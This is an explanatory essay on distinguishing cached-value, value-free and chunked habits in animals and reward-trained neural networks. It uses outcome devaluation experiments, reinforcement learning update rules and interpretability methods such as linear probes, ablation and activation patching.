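# Using probes of trained networks to tell cached-value, value-free and chunked habits apart

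## Outcome devaluation, three accounts of habit, and probes

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to tell habits from deliberate actions. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat, for instance by giving it a drug that makes it ill after it has eaten some, and puts it back in front of the lever. A rat with only moderate training presses much less than before. After long training, rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want.

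A neural network that has learned from reward, whether to play a game or to write text, might also keep producing an action after its outcome has lost its value. The study of animal habit offers three explanations. The agent may be relying on an outdated stored estimate of how much reward pressing the lever brings. It may have a direct link from the sight of the lever to the press, with no estimate of reward. Or the press may be part of a longer sequence that runs to its end once started. These explanations often predict the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart by watching a rat. In an artificial network, though, researchers can read, delete or overwrite any internal number.

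### The devaluation test

*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes the standard procedure. Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets, over about four daily sessions for moderate training or fifteen for extensive training. Then, with the lever removed, they eat the pellets and receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill. (Letting a rat eat its fill of the pellets also works, for as long as the rat stays full.) Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts presses, which no longer produce pellets.

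The whole design depends on withholding the pellets at this last stage, which psychologists call testing in extinction. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat would press, taste one, dislike it and press less, as would any creature able to learn from a bad experience. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) report in *Hierarchical Action Control* that when the lever delivers the devalued food, extensively trained rats give up pressing about as fast as modestly trained ones. When no pellets come, the rat can rely only on its earlier learning. It has learned that pressing brings pellets and, separately, that pellets bring nausea, and the test measures whether it combines the two.

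Doing so is goal-directed control: choosing an action because of the outcome that the agent expects from it and what that outcome is now worth. For the lever, the calculation is short:

worth of pressing = chance that a press brings a pellet × current worth of a pellet

If a press delivers a pellet 60% of the time and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.6. Once nausea has reduced the pellet's value to 0, pressing is also worth 0, and an agent that multiplies probability by value can work that out without pressing again. An agent that never computes this product has no way to apply what it learned from the nausea to the lever.

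Testing without reward (extinction) reduces pressing on its own, so experimenters need a comparison group. In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, Dezfouli and Balleine report an experiment in which moderately trained rats earned 120 deliveries of sugar solution and overtrained rats earned 360. Half of the rats then ate their fill of sugar and half ate their fill of ordinary chow, before all of them got five minutes with an unrewarded lever. Moderately trained rats pressed less when full of sugar than when full of chow, but overtrained rats showed no reliable difference. "Insensitive to devaluation" therefore means that devalued and non-devalued animals press about equally often, even if both eventually stop.

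A rat that fails the devaluation test has not necessarily formed a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the evidence for habit is the absence of a devaluation effect, and that an animal that was confused, had forgotten, or had trouble combining its beliefs with its desires would produce the same result. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, also note that in many studies actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, and that residual pressing can come from incomplete devaluation or from an animal checking whether the lever still gives nothing. For humans, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found only one laboratory study that had produced habits by overtraining, and two larger studies that failed to replicate it. The same problem of interpretation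 applies to networks, since a network that keeps pressing may have failed to register that the pellet changed.

### Three accounts of why the pressing continues

On the cached-value account, the agent keeps one number for the lever, V, and after each press moves it part of the way toward the reward it got:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and r − V is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. If a pellet is worth 1 and α = 0.1, V rises from zero to 0.995 after fifty rewarded presses. The pellets then make the rat ill. Because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since training, there is no prediction error for pressing, and V is still 0.995 when the lever returns. During the test each unrewarded press counts as r = 0, and V falls to about 0.35 after ten presses, but it falls in the same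 way for a rat whose pellets are still good. The two groups press alike, and the experimenter records a habit. If the lever had delivered the sickening pellets during the test, with r = −1, V would have fallen below zero by the seventh press and the data would no longer have shown a habit.

Most tasks have more than one step, so researchers write V(s) for the average future reward from a state s, and Q(s,a) for the average future reward after taking action a in that state. Q-learning, a common way to learn Q, keeps the same update but replaces r with r + γ max Q(s′,a′). Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less. This spreads value backward from the pellet to the steps before it. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) treats a stored Q as the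 saved answer to one query about the future, which is quick to look up but of little help with other queries. Drummond and Niv explain that the agent can't subtract the pellet's share from this answer because it stored only the total, not the parts that made it up.

Learning of this kind is called model-free reinforcement learning, because the agent has no model of what its actions lead to. Drummond and Niv credit Nathaniel Daw and colleagues with proposing it as a theory of habit, and planning with a model of the world as a theory of goal-directed action. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) later added detail about how the two share control. In its model, the agent acts on its cached values unless knowing the exact value of an action would be worth more than the reward it loses while working that value out.

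Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig took reward out of the habit altogether. In *Habits without values* (2019) they modelled habits that grow because the agent has recently taken an action, with no record of outcomes. For each situation the agent stores a habit strength, H, for every available action. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* sets out a rule of this kind for a choice between two actions:

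H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action taken

H ← H + α(0 − H) for the action not taken

Actions with a higher H are more likely next time. Since the learning rule doesn't include r, n repetitions starting from zero give H = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, whatever the action earned. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule in a model where options race toward a threshold and habit strength gives an option a head start. With α = 0.04, lever pressing reached an H just under 0.75 after 40 training trials and close to 1 after 240. The simulated agents became insensitive to devaluation at around 170 trials, when the head start was large enough to offset the pellet's lost value.

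If every press produces a pellet worth 1, the rules for V and H are the same formula, so the two numbers rise together. They diverge when reward varies. When only half the presses produce a pellet, V goes to around 0.5, while H still goes to 1 if the agent keeps pressing.

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that a habit system that ignores reward can still settle on useful actions, because it learns from every action the agent takes, including those the goal-directed system chose. While the pellets are good, the goal-directed system keeps choosing the lever, so the habit strength, H, of pressing it grows. In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon finds that B is better, but habit strength keeps favouring A until the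 agent has been choosing B consistently, long after the swap.

The value-free account rests on an objection to the cached-value account. In model-free learning, reward determines the stored value, which in turn determines the choice. Miller and colleagues argue that this misses what many psychologists, from William James onward, meant by habit, which forms through repetition whether or not the repeated action was rewarded. Nebe and colleagues agree, and tested the idea on people by varying how often participants chose an option independently of its value. More frequent choice in training led to stronger habits at test, and these habits had little relation to the value-based measures that other laboratories use. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also treats repetition as a value-free influence on choice, distinct from model-free learning.

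The appeal to tradition is only partly fair, because the tradition was divided. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, describe the classic habit as a link between stimulus and response that forms through repetition, with reward affecting how fast it forms. According to Drummond and Niv, Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens the link without becoming part of what the animal learns. This is close to direct policy learning, in which reward adjusts the tendency to act but the agent stores no estimate of reward, and so has no cached value.

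Dezfouli and Balleine objected to cached values for a different reason. After retraining their rats, they arranged for sugar to arrive every ten seconds, except that each press delayed it by ten seconds. A cached-value learner should soon stop pressing, because it gets plenty of feedback that pressing turns out worse than expected and holding off turns out better. The moderately trained rats pressed less, but the overtrained rats pressed as much as control animals whose presses had no effect on the sugar. A very low learning rate could account for this persistence, but Dezfouli and Balleine preferred to drop model-free learning and explain habits as action chunks, which are sequences that the agent selects and runs as one unit.

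Chunking is defined by the initial selection, in which the agent uses goal-directed evaluation to compare options that include both single actions and whole sequences. If it picks the sequence (a₁, a₂, a₃), it then does a₂ because it has just done a₁, and a₃ because it has just done a₂. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, stress that the chunk as a whole may have a value but the steps inside it have none, and that the agent ignores whatever it could learn along the way. Melnikoff and colleagues use the example of a regular tea drinker, who decides once to make tea and then puts in the teabag, adds the water and pours without deciding again.

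An agent that considered the current value of pellets before every lever press would stop pressing after devaluation, even if it had chunked its actions. For the press to survive devaluation, it has to be part of a chunk, perhaps with the approach to the food tray that follows it, and something has to start that chunk without re-evaluating the pellet. The chunking account, unlike the other two, therefore needs facts about where sequences begin.

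An agent can have more than one kind of habit. Morris and Cushman redesigned a well-known two-stage choice task so that cached values and chunks would affect people's choices differently, and found both. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports habits that strengthen through repetition alone and models them as sequences, which are in effect value-free chunks. A trained network could also have several kinds of habit.

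### What researchers can measure inside a network

A policy is a function π(a|s) that gives the probability that an agent takes action a in state s. When the policy is a neural network, its input is the state represented as numbers, such as the pixels of a game screen or an encoding of the text so far, and its output is a probability for each possible move or next word.

A critic is the part of some learning systems that estimates expected reward during training. The prediction errors computed from its estimates tell the learning algorithm which actions to make more likely, but the critic doesn't choose actions itself, and a separate critic can be thrown away once training is over. Expected reward is in the critic by design, so finding it there is no evidence that the policy relies on a cached value. (Many systems blur the line by letting policy and critic share most of one network.)

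The network computes layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations. For one input, the activations at one layer form a list, or vector, h.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, h. To probe for expected reward, researchers record h in many states, compute the average reward that followed each state, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b approximates that average. If the fit is also accurate on new states, the activations contain information about expected reward, though the policy may not use it.

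The other tools change the network's activity instead of reading it. In ablation, researchers remove or zero part of the activations and observe the effect on behaviour. If they erase the direction that a probe found and the agent presses exactly as before, the pressing probably didn't depend on that direction. In steering, they add a chosen vector to h, scaled up or down, to push behaviour one way. The vector might, for example, point in a direction along which estimated reward rises. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another, for example from a run with a worthless pellet into a run with a good one. If the network then stops pressing, the copied activations carried information about the pellet's value.

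In a devaluation test on a network, researchers can freeze the weights, the settings that training adjusts, so that no stored V or H is updated in them during the test. But a network with a memory of earlier steps, or a language model with the earlier text in view, can still react to a bad outcome within the same episode, so withholding the outcome still matters.

Suppose a network fails this test and keeps pressing for a pellet that it demonstrably represents as worthless. What patterns in its activations, or what effects of editing them, would indicate that it uses a cached value, a value-free habit or an action chunk?

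## Why choices alone do not separate the accounts

Even a long record of a network's choices is usually not enough to tell the three accounts apart, which is why we need to look inside the network. Choices depend on how the options compare, and very different stored numbers can give the same comparison.

### Different numbers, same choices

Many models of choice turn stored numbers into probabilities with a rule called softmax. For an action a in state s,

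π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/T)

The sum runs over every action b available in s. The temperature T sets how random the choices are. At a low T the agent takes the best action nearly every time, and at a high T it chooses almost at random.

Suppose a rat can press the lever or wait, and its cached values for the two are Q = (2, 1). At T = 1 it presses with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. A second rat with Q = (10, 9) presses with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁹), which is also about 0.73, because adding 8 to both values multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁸. Adding any other constant to both values also leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the constant can differ from state to state.

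Yet the first rat expects a reward of 1.73, averaged over its own choices, and the second expects 9.73. A third rat might have no estimate of reward, only action preferences of 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting, and it would also press 73% of the time. An observer who sees only choices therefore can't infer the level of these numbers. The observer can't infer their scale either, because T is unknown and Q = (20, 10) at T = 10 gives the same probabilities. Devaluation doesn't distinguish the rats, because none of them changes its numbers until it acts again.

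A softmax over values can also exactly reproduce any policy that gives every action some chance, if Q(s,a) = T log π(a|s), where T is the softmax temperature. So we can always find "values" that fit the choices in a given state, even if the agent that made them has none.

Adding more states does not necessarily separate the accounts. If a door connects two rooms, one where Q = (2, 1) and one where Q = (10, 9), an agent with cached values will prefer the second room, so its choice at the door reflects the difference in level. But a table of preferences with an entry for the door can produce the same choice, and so can a table of habit strengths if the agent has usually chosen the second room.

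### Learning from reward without storing an estimate of it

The third rat's preferences could have come from repetition alone, as in a value-free habit, or from reward through direct policy learning, which needs no stored estimate of reward. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, review behavioural and neural findings that they think direct policy models explain more simply than models that compare learned values. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a direct policy model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model with equally many free parameters. That comparison used only one model of each kind, so it doesn't rule out every way of learning values.

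A standard algorithm of this type is REINFORCE. The agent acts, adds up the reward R that follows, and changes the policy in proportion to R, in the direction that makes the action more likely. If the policy is a softmax (at T = 1) over two preferences, z(press) and z(wait), the changes after a press are:

z(press) ← z(press) + αR(1 − π(press))

z(wait) ← z(wait) − αRπ(wait)

If both preferences start at 0, with α = 0.1 and a pellet worth 1, the first rewarded press moves the preference for pressing to 0.05 and the preference for waiting to −0.05. The probability of pressing rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. A cached value stops changing, on average, once it matches the average reward, but these preferences keep moving apart, ever more slowly, as long as pressing is rewarded and waiting isn't. This happens whether a pellet is worth 1 or 5, so a preference of 3 doesn't mean that the agent expects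 a reward of 3.

Many systems add a bonus for keeping choices varied, which makes the preferences settle. In a one-step choice like this one, the gap between the preferences ends up equal to the difference in reward divided by the weight of the bonus. The policy then encodes how much better pressing is than waiting, but still not how much reward either brings.

A direct policy learner fits neither the cached-value nor the value-free account. Like a cached-value learner, it keeps pressing in the devaluation test because it hasn't pressed since the pellets lost their worth. But it has no cached value, and its habit isn't value-free either, because its tendencies depended on what each action earned. A learner whose policy was shaped by reward may therefore store no value, so failing to find one doesn't show that repetition alone built the habit.

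Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object to calling these methods value-free. REINFORCE updates the policy using R, the total reward that followed the action, which is a one-sample estimate of Q(s,a). Replacing R with the immediate reward generally leads to a worse policy, except in tasks where a choice doesn't affect what comes later, because there the immediate reward is all that value has to measure. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of such tasks in experiments has obscured the role of value. They call the estimates "volatile" because the agent uses them to update the policy but doesn't keep them from one episode to the next and can't use them when choosing an action.

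They are right about learning. But their argument concerns the whole learning agent, including the algorithm that updates it, whereas a probe examines only the trained network. By the time training ends, the estimates that guided it may have left nothing behind except the policy. (The network may still have learned to represent expected reward for some other reason, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.)

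### Maze agents with consistent preferences

The choices of trained agents can follow a single scale of worth quite closely. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes that they saw as images. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. Twelve agents trained on one object only, and the other 96 had a second training stage, in some cases with the same object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 test objects, some in colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

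To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This check also included 190 or so further agents, which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.)

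The result is not trivial, because 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs and nothing in training required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never pursued. It is evidence against the agents acting erratically in new mazes or following an unrelated rule for each pair, but it doesn't show that they store values. Elo scores have the same freedom as the Q values above. Brown and Young shift each agent's scores so that reaching neither object counts as zero, which changes none of the predictions.

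A scale like this could also come from visual resemblance. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted the network most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted it least. A network that heads for whatever looks most like its old goal would also make consistent choices. The same caution applies to learning models fitted to the choices of Llama, a language model.

After the second stage of training, agents were still attracted to features that had earned reward only in the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and for diamonds. Brown and Young also predicted preferences from training history. A model that simulated both stages got the direction right in about 88% of cases, compared with 77% for one that considered only the last stage.

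All the accounts allow this apparently outdated habit. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so there was no new reward to update a cached value for them and no competing action to weaken a habit of approaching them. Even a goal-directed agent might keep approaching blue diamonds, because it had no evidence that they had stopped giving reward.

Another of the findings can be explained with or without stored expectations. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross was much less drawn to crosses than one trained on the red cross alone. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking, and commonly explain it by prediction error. On that account, red already predicts the reward, so there is little left for the cross to predict. Brown and Young's model also produces blocking, but it predicts no rewards. It adjusts preferences so that the agent reaches the goal more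 often. Once redness is enough to bring the agent to the goal, making crosses attractive improves little.

Their agents do contain expected reward in one sense. Training used a critic that shared most of the network with the policy. The same 512 numbers feed one linear layer that scores the four moves and another that estimates future reward. A linear probe on those numbers should therefore find expected reward, at least in mazes like those used for training. The agents' choices don't show whether the layer that scores the moves uses expected reward.

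### What experiments on behaviour can reveal

Watching an agent is the weakest way to study its behaviour, because agents that look identical may act differently when their surroundings change. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the left end when the floor was sand and at the right end when it was grass. When the pill was on the left, both agents went left with probability 0.996. The experimenters then varied the pill's position independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other, which had been following the floor, did so with probability 0.536, little better than chance.

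A comparable experiment for habits varies the size of the reward while keeping the number of repetitions equal. Suppose an agent presses two levers 50 times each, with only one lever available at a time. The left lever's pellets are worth 1 and the right lever's are worth 3. At α = 0.1, both habit strengths reach 0.995, while the cached values reach 0.995 and 2.985. Both kinds of pellet are then made worthless, and the levers are offered together without feedback. A cached value favours the right lever, while a value-free habit gives no preference. A preference for the right lever would therefore be good evidence against a purely value-free habit, but it wouldn't establish a cached value, because in direct policy learning the larger reward would also have strengthened the tendency to press the right lever more.

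The reverse design keeps reward equal and varies repetition. It needs long training because cached values also grow with experience at first. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, a lever that always gives a reward of 1 has a cached value V of only 0.65 after ten presses. If repetition still affects choice after the values have settled, cached values can't easily explain the effect. A direct policy learner could still show it, though, because its preferences can keep growing.

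Nebe and colleagues addressed this by including a task with no external reward, in which they told participants how often to choose each option. Their results suggest that habits can form even then. Such a task provides little reward for learning cached values or for learning a policy directly, unless people find it rewarding just to follow the instructions correctly.

Restoring feedback also separates the accounts, at least in theory. Suppose a cached-value agent and a REINFORCE agent both press 99% of the time, waiting earns nothing, and every press earns a reward of −1. With α = 0.1, the cached-value agent prefers waiting after seven presses, as in the earlier example with sickening pellets. The REINFORCE agent takes about 500 presses to reach an even chance of pressing, because an agent that nearly always presses changes its preferences very little each time. A value-free habit doesn't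 weaken until something else makes the agent choose differently.

In practice, the learning rate is unknown. A cached-value agent with α of about 0.0013 would take as long as the REINFORCE agent, and Fox and Loewenstein point out that in some cases aspects of the two kinds of learning map onto each other. Artificial networks are harder still to test this way, because a network with frozen weights relearns nothing beyond what it can pick up within an episode. If researchers restart training, the speed of relearning depends heavily on the algorithm they pick, so it is weak evidence of what the network had stored before.

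Action chunks should show up in errors and timing. Suppose a rat normally presses the lever and then runs to the food tray, and the experimenter moves the tray just after the press. A rat executing a chunk heads for the old position because the press triggers the run. A rat that chooses each step from what it now sees may correct itself, but it might make the same mistake if the new scene looks enough like the old one. Errors are therefore most informative when the change is obvious.

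Timing can help identify chunks in animals, which may pause before a chunk and then move quickly through it. It does not help with an ordinary game-playing network, because the network does the same amount of computation for every move. Even when a chunk is clear, a cached value, a habit strength or a fresh evaluation could have started it. Experiments that devalue whole sequences in rats have some bearing on this question.

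An animal may keep responding after devaluation because its habit is strong or because its goal-directed control is weak, as Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) note in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. The devaluation test can't distinguish the two, and these experiments don't either. Gillan, Otto and colleagues tested 90 people on a game in which each choice usually led to one picture but led to another 30% of the time. The pictures paid out coins with slowly changing probabilities. Someone who relies on cached values tends to repeat a choice that led to a coin, while someone who plans takes into account that, if the coin came by the rare route, the other choice is more likely to lead back to the same picture.

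The experimenters then made one type of coin worthless. People who had planned more in the game were better at giving up responses for that coin, but the strength of their cached-value learning had no detectable relation to how well they did this. Weak goal-directed control therefore seems a better explanation than strong cached values for why some people kept responding. The result doesn't show what produced their responses when they weren't planning.

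### When the devaluation does not register

An agent can also fail the test without any habit, because the outcome is still worth something to it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this happened in earlier human experiments. In those studies, people learned to press keys for two snacks, ate one of them until they were full, then pressed the keys again. Most participants hardly changed their pressing, even after a single day of training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits very fast. But participants knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned straight away, so some may have kept pressing because they wanted the snack for later.

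Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They analysed data from 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Pictures showed which key would earn a diamond and which a gold bar, and both added to the student's payment. After training, the students read a message saying that one of the two would now reduce their payment. They rated how pleasant they found each outcome, then did the task again at their own pace, without seeing any diamonds or gold.

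Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that now cost money, and the amount of training did not significantly affect how selectively they did so. Statistical clustering put 71 students in a cluster that adapted strongly and 36 in one that adapted less, though most of the 36 still pressed less for the devalued outcome. The less sensitive cluster was also smaller after three days of training than after one, whereas habit formation should have made it larger.

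The ratings help explain who kept pressing. Students who saw a bigger difference in pleasantness between the two outcomes changed their pressing more, with a correlation of 0.32. In data from two of the snack experiments, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.28. Reported changes in hunger were not significantly related to pressing. The students gave their ratings before the final test, so they can't have been justifying their later presses.

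These correlations are modest, and they come from analyses that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had not planned. Incomplete devaluation probably explains part of the continued pressing, but much of the variation remains unexplained. The study also had no comparison group that ate snacks until full, so the switch from food to money and the change in devaluation method could both have contributed to the difference from earlier results.

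The study also does not show that people lack habits, because a self-paced test gives them time to override a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned which of four responses went with each of four pictures, and then had to use new responses for two of the pictures. People who had practised for four days gave the old response more often than people who had practised once, but only when they had to answer quickly.

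To guard against this, researchers can check separately that the agent no longer wants the outcome. Gillan and colleagues told participants that the container for one colour of coin was full, then gave them four seconds to grab coins from a display of ten gold and ten silver ones. Participants who understood this should collect mostly the other colour. Researchers could test a network in the same way by putting the devalued pellet and a good one within its reach. If it takes the good one but still presses the lever for the devalued one, the devaluation has registered at least in part. If it takes the devalued one, the result is ambiguous, because the network may not have registered the change or may have a habit of taking pellets.

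## What each account predicts inside a network

The three accounts differ more in their predictions about the numbers a network stores than about the choices it makes. In most training, the action that earns the most reward is also the most frequent, so a number that tracks reward also tracks repetition. To derive distinct predictions, we need an agent whose training separates how often an action is repeated from how much reward it earns.

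### An agent with 40 cues

In this example, a network sees one of 40 pictures, or cues, and can press a lever or wait. Pressing earns food pellets for 20 of the cues and sugar water for the other 20, while waiting earns nothing. The reward is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, with four cues for each combination of food and value. The cues are random patterns, so their appearance doesn't predict the reward. During training, an experimenter guides the network through exactly 50 presses for each cue, so that it presses as often for a reward of 1 as for a reward of 5.

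With a learning rate of α = 0.1, a cue that earns 4 ends up with

V = 4 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 3.98

H = 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

Across the 40 cues, cached values run from about 1 to about 5, but every habit strength is 0.995. A network that stores only habit strengths contains nothing that distinguishes a small reward from a large one.

Direct policy learning falls in between, because the agent holds no estimate of reward but the gap between its preferences for pressing and waiting grows with reward. After 50 presses under the REINFORCE rule, the preference for pressing exceeds the preference for waiting by about 2.2 if the reward is 1, 3.7 if it is 4 and 3.9 if it is 5.

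The experimenter now makes the pellets worthless, away from the lever, then tests the agent without showing it what its presses earn. If the weights are frozen, V stays at 3.98 and H at 0.995. If learning stays on and only the outcome is hidden, V has no reward to learn from, but H rises slowly because the rule in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* strengthens whichever action the agent takes.

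Cached value, habit strength and policy preferences change differently with feedback. Suppose learning is on and the agent presses ten more times for a cue that used to earn 4, each time getting a pellet that is now worth 0. The cached value falls to 3.98 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.39, while habit strength rises to 0.998. Under plain REINFORCE the preferences don't change, because the rule multiplies every change by the reward, which is 0. Many algorithms learn from a critic's prediction error instead of the raw reward. In that case the gap between the preferences shrinks slowly, from 3.7 to about 3.5 after ten presses, if the critic starts at 3.98 and also has a learning rate of 0.1.

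A goal-directed agent's estimates would change for more cues. After ten bad pellets, it learns that pellets are worthless, so its estimate falls for all 20 pellet cues, including the 19 it hasn't pressed for again, but doesn't change for the sugar-water cues. Learning in a cached-value network might also spread from one cue to others, but if the pictures are random, there is no reason for it to favor pellet cues.

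### Five measurements and what they separate

The table below again covers the ordinary test, with frozen weights and hidden outcomes. The "readout" is the output of a linear probe for reward size, and the second column describes a pellet cue that used to earn 4. In the last column, the agent presses, runs to the food tray and eats, in that order. Accounts with the same letter in a column predict the same result, so that measurement can't separate them.

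| Account | Is reward size decodable on new cues? | What does the readout do after devaluation? | Is outcome identity decodable? | What happens when the value readout is lowered? | Where in a sequence does an edit work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | Yes (a) | Stays at 3.98 (a) | Not necessarily (a) | Pressing falls (a) | At every step (a) |
| Value-free habit | No (b) | No value to read (b) | Not necessarily (a) | Nothing (b) | At every step, if the edit changes habit strength (a) |
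| Action chunk | Not after the first step (b) | No value to read after the first step (b) | Not necessarily (a) | Nothing after the first step (b) | Only at the first step (b) |
| Direct policy learning | Yes, from the strength of preference (a) | Stays the same (a) | Not necessarily (a) | Pressing falls (a) | At every step (a) |
| Goal-directed control that missed the devaluation | Yes (a) | Stays near 4 (a) | Yes (b) | Pressing falls (a) | At every step, or only at the first if it plans the whole sequence (a or b) |

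"New cues" are cues the agent has already met but the probe was not fitted on. A probe that reads several hundred activations can fit any 40 numbers perfectly, so researchers would fit it on, say, 30 of the cues and test it on the other ten. It will succeed on those ten only if the network encodes reward size the same way for every cue. A cached-value agent has such a code if V lies along one direction in its activations. A goal-directed agent needs the same quantity to choose. With an action chunk, a probe could find a value for the whole chunk just before the press, but none for the run or the eating.

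After devaluation, the readout does not change in the cached-value agent, because no new reward has updated the cached value. It also does not change in the goal-directed agent that failed to detect the devaluation, because that agent still multiplies the chance of a pellet by the pellet's old value. A readout that dropped to zero for pellet cues while the agent kept pressing would be informative, because it would mean that the network had computed the right value and something else was producing the press.

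Only goal-directed control needs to represent which food is coming. A cached value of 3.98 is the same number whether it is for pellets or sugar water, and a habit strength or a preference carries even less information about food. But a network may represent the food for an unrelated reason, perhaps because eating a pellet takes different movements from drinking. Finding the food's identity with a probe is therefore weak evidence for goal-directed control, but not finding it is fairly strong evidence against, provided the probe was good enough to detect it.

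Lowering the readout tests whether the agent uses it. At a softmax temperature of 1, a cached-value agent presses for the cue worth 3.98 with probability 0.98. If researchers subtract 3.98 from the value of pressing, the probability drops to 0.5. The edit must lower the value of pressing relative to waiting. A probe for V(s), the expected reward of the whole situation, may find a direction that feeds both options equally. Lowering that direction would not change the agent's choices, just as adding 8 to both of the rat's values did not change the rat's. A null result can therefore come from an agent that does choose by cached values. Researchers also need controls for damage to the network, which could itself reduce pressing.

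The last column is the one that singles out chunks. If researchers lower the value of running after the agent has pressed, a cached-value agent may stop halfway to the tray. An agent that is executing a chunk runs on, because having pressed is what triggers the run. To stop it, they would have to intervene before the press or disrupt whatever keeps its place in the sequence. (Finding where a trained network's sequences begin is a problem of its own.)

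Some agents would match parts of two rows. A network with value-free chunks, like the human habits in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, would match the chunk row in the last column and the value-free row in the others. Lowering a value readout would not affect this network, even at the first step.

The table lists the same predictions for cached values and direct policy learning. Under both accounts, a probe can decode reward size from the network, the decoded size doesn't change after devaluation, and the network presses less when researchers lower the encoded size. Two additions to the design would help tell the accounts apart.

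One way to tell a preference from a cached value is to vary the number of presses for a few extra cues. Under plain REINFORCE, the gap between the preferences depends on both reward and repetition, so 50 presses for a reward of 2 and 100 presses for a reward of 1 both leave a gap of about 2.9. The cached values for these two cues are 1.99 and 1.00. If the readout is the same for both cues, it is probably a preference.

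A bonus for varied choices removes this confusion, because the gap between preferences then settles at a size set by the difference in reward. Researchers could then reward waiting as well as pressing. A cue that gives a reward of 4 for pressing and 3 for waiting produces the same gap as a cue that gives 1 and 0, but a cached-value agent stores different values for the two cues. If a probe finds the higher reward level, it has found information that direct policy learning doesn't need, although a critic sharing the network could have put it there.

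### A teaching signal for repetition in mice

The value-free account requires a learning signal that ignores reward. In the rule for H, this signal is the action prediction error, 1 − H, which is the difference between the action the agent took and how strongly it predicted that action. For the 40-cue agent, the first worthless pellet produces a reward prediction error of −3.98 but an action prediction error of only 0.005, because the agent always presses.

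In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in the brains of mice. They credit two models of habit, those in *Habits without values* and *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, with predicting that dopamine might carry the signal. Each mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of overlapping tones, and then had to go left or right for water, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions.

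Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose when water came and dipped when it didn't, as a reward prediction error should. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the back, rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the outcome.

A signal that tracks turning could simply reflect movement, but an action prediction error should also shrink as the action becomes more predictable, and this signal did. It declined over training, even when Greenstreet and colleagues accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice for the same sound the time before. It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that a familiar movement followed an unfamiliar cue.

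To check whether reward affected the signal, the experimenters occasionally tripled the water or left it out, and in other sessions they tripled the water at one port. Neither change had a detectable effect in the tail, while the ventral signal responded to both. The tail was not responding to the tones either, since leaving them out made no significant difference and playing them to freely exploring mice produced no significant response. Models in which dopamine signalled movement alone, novelty or salience did not consistently match the recordings.

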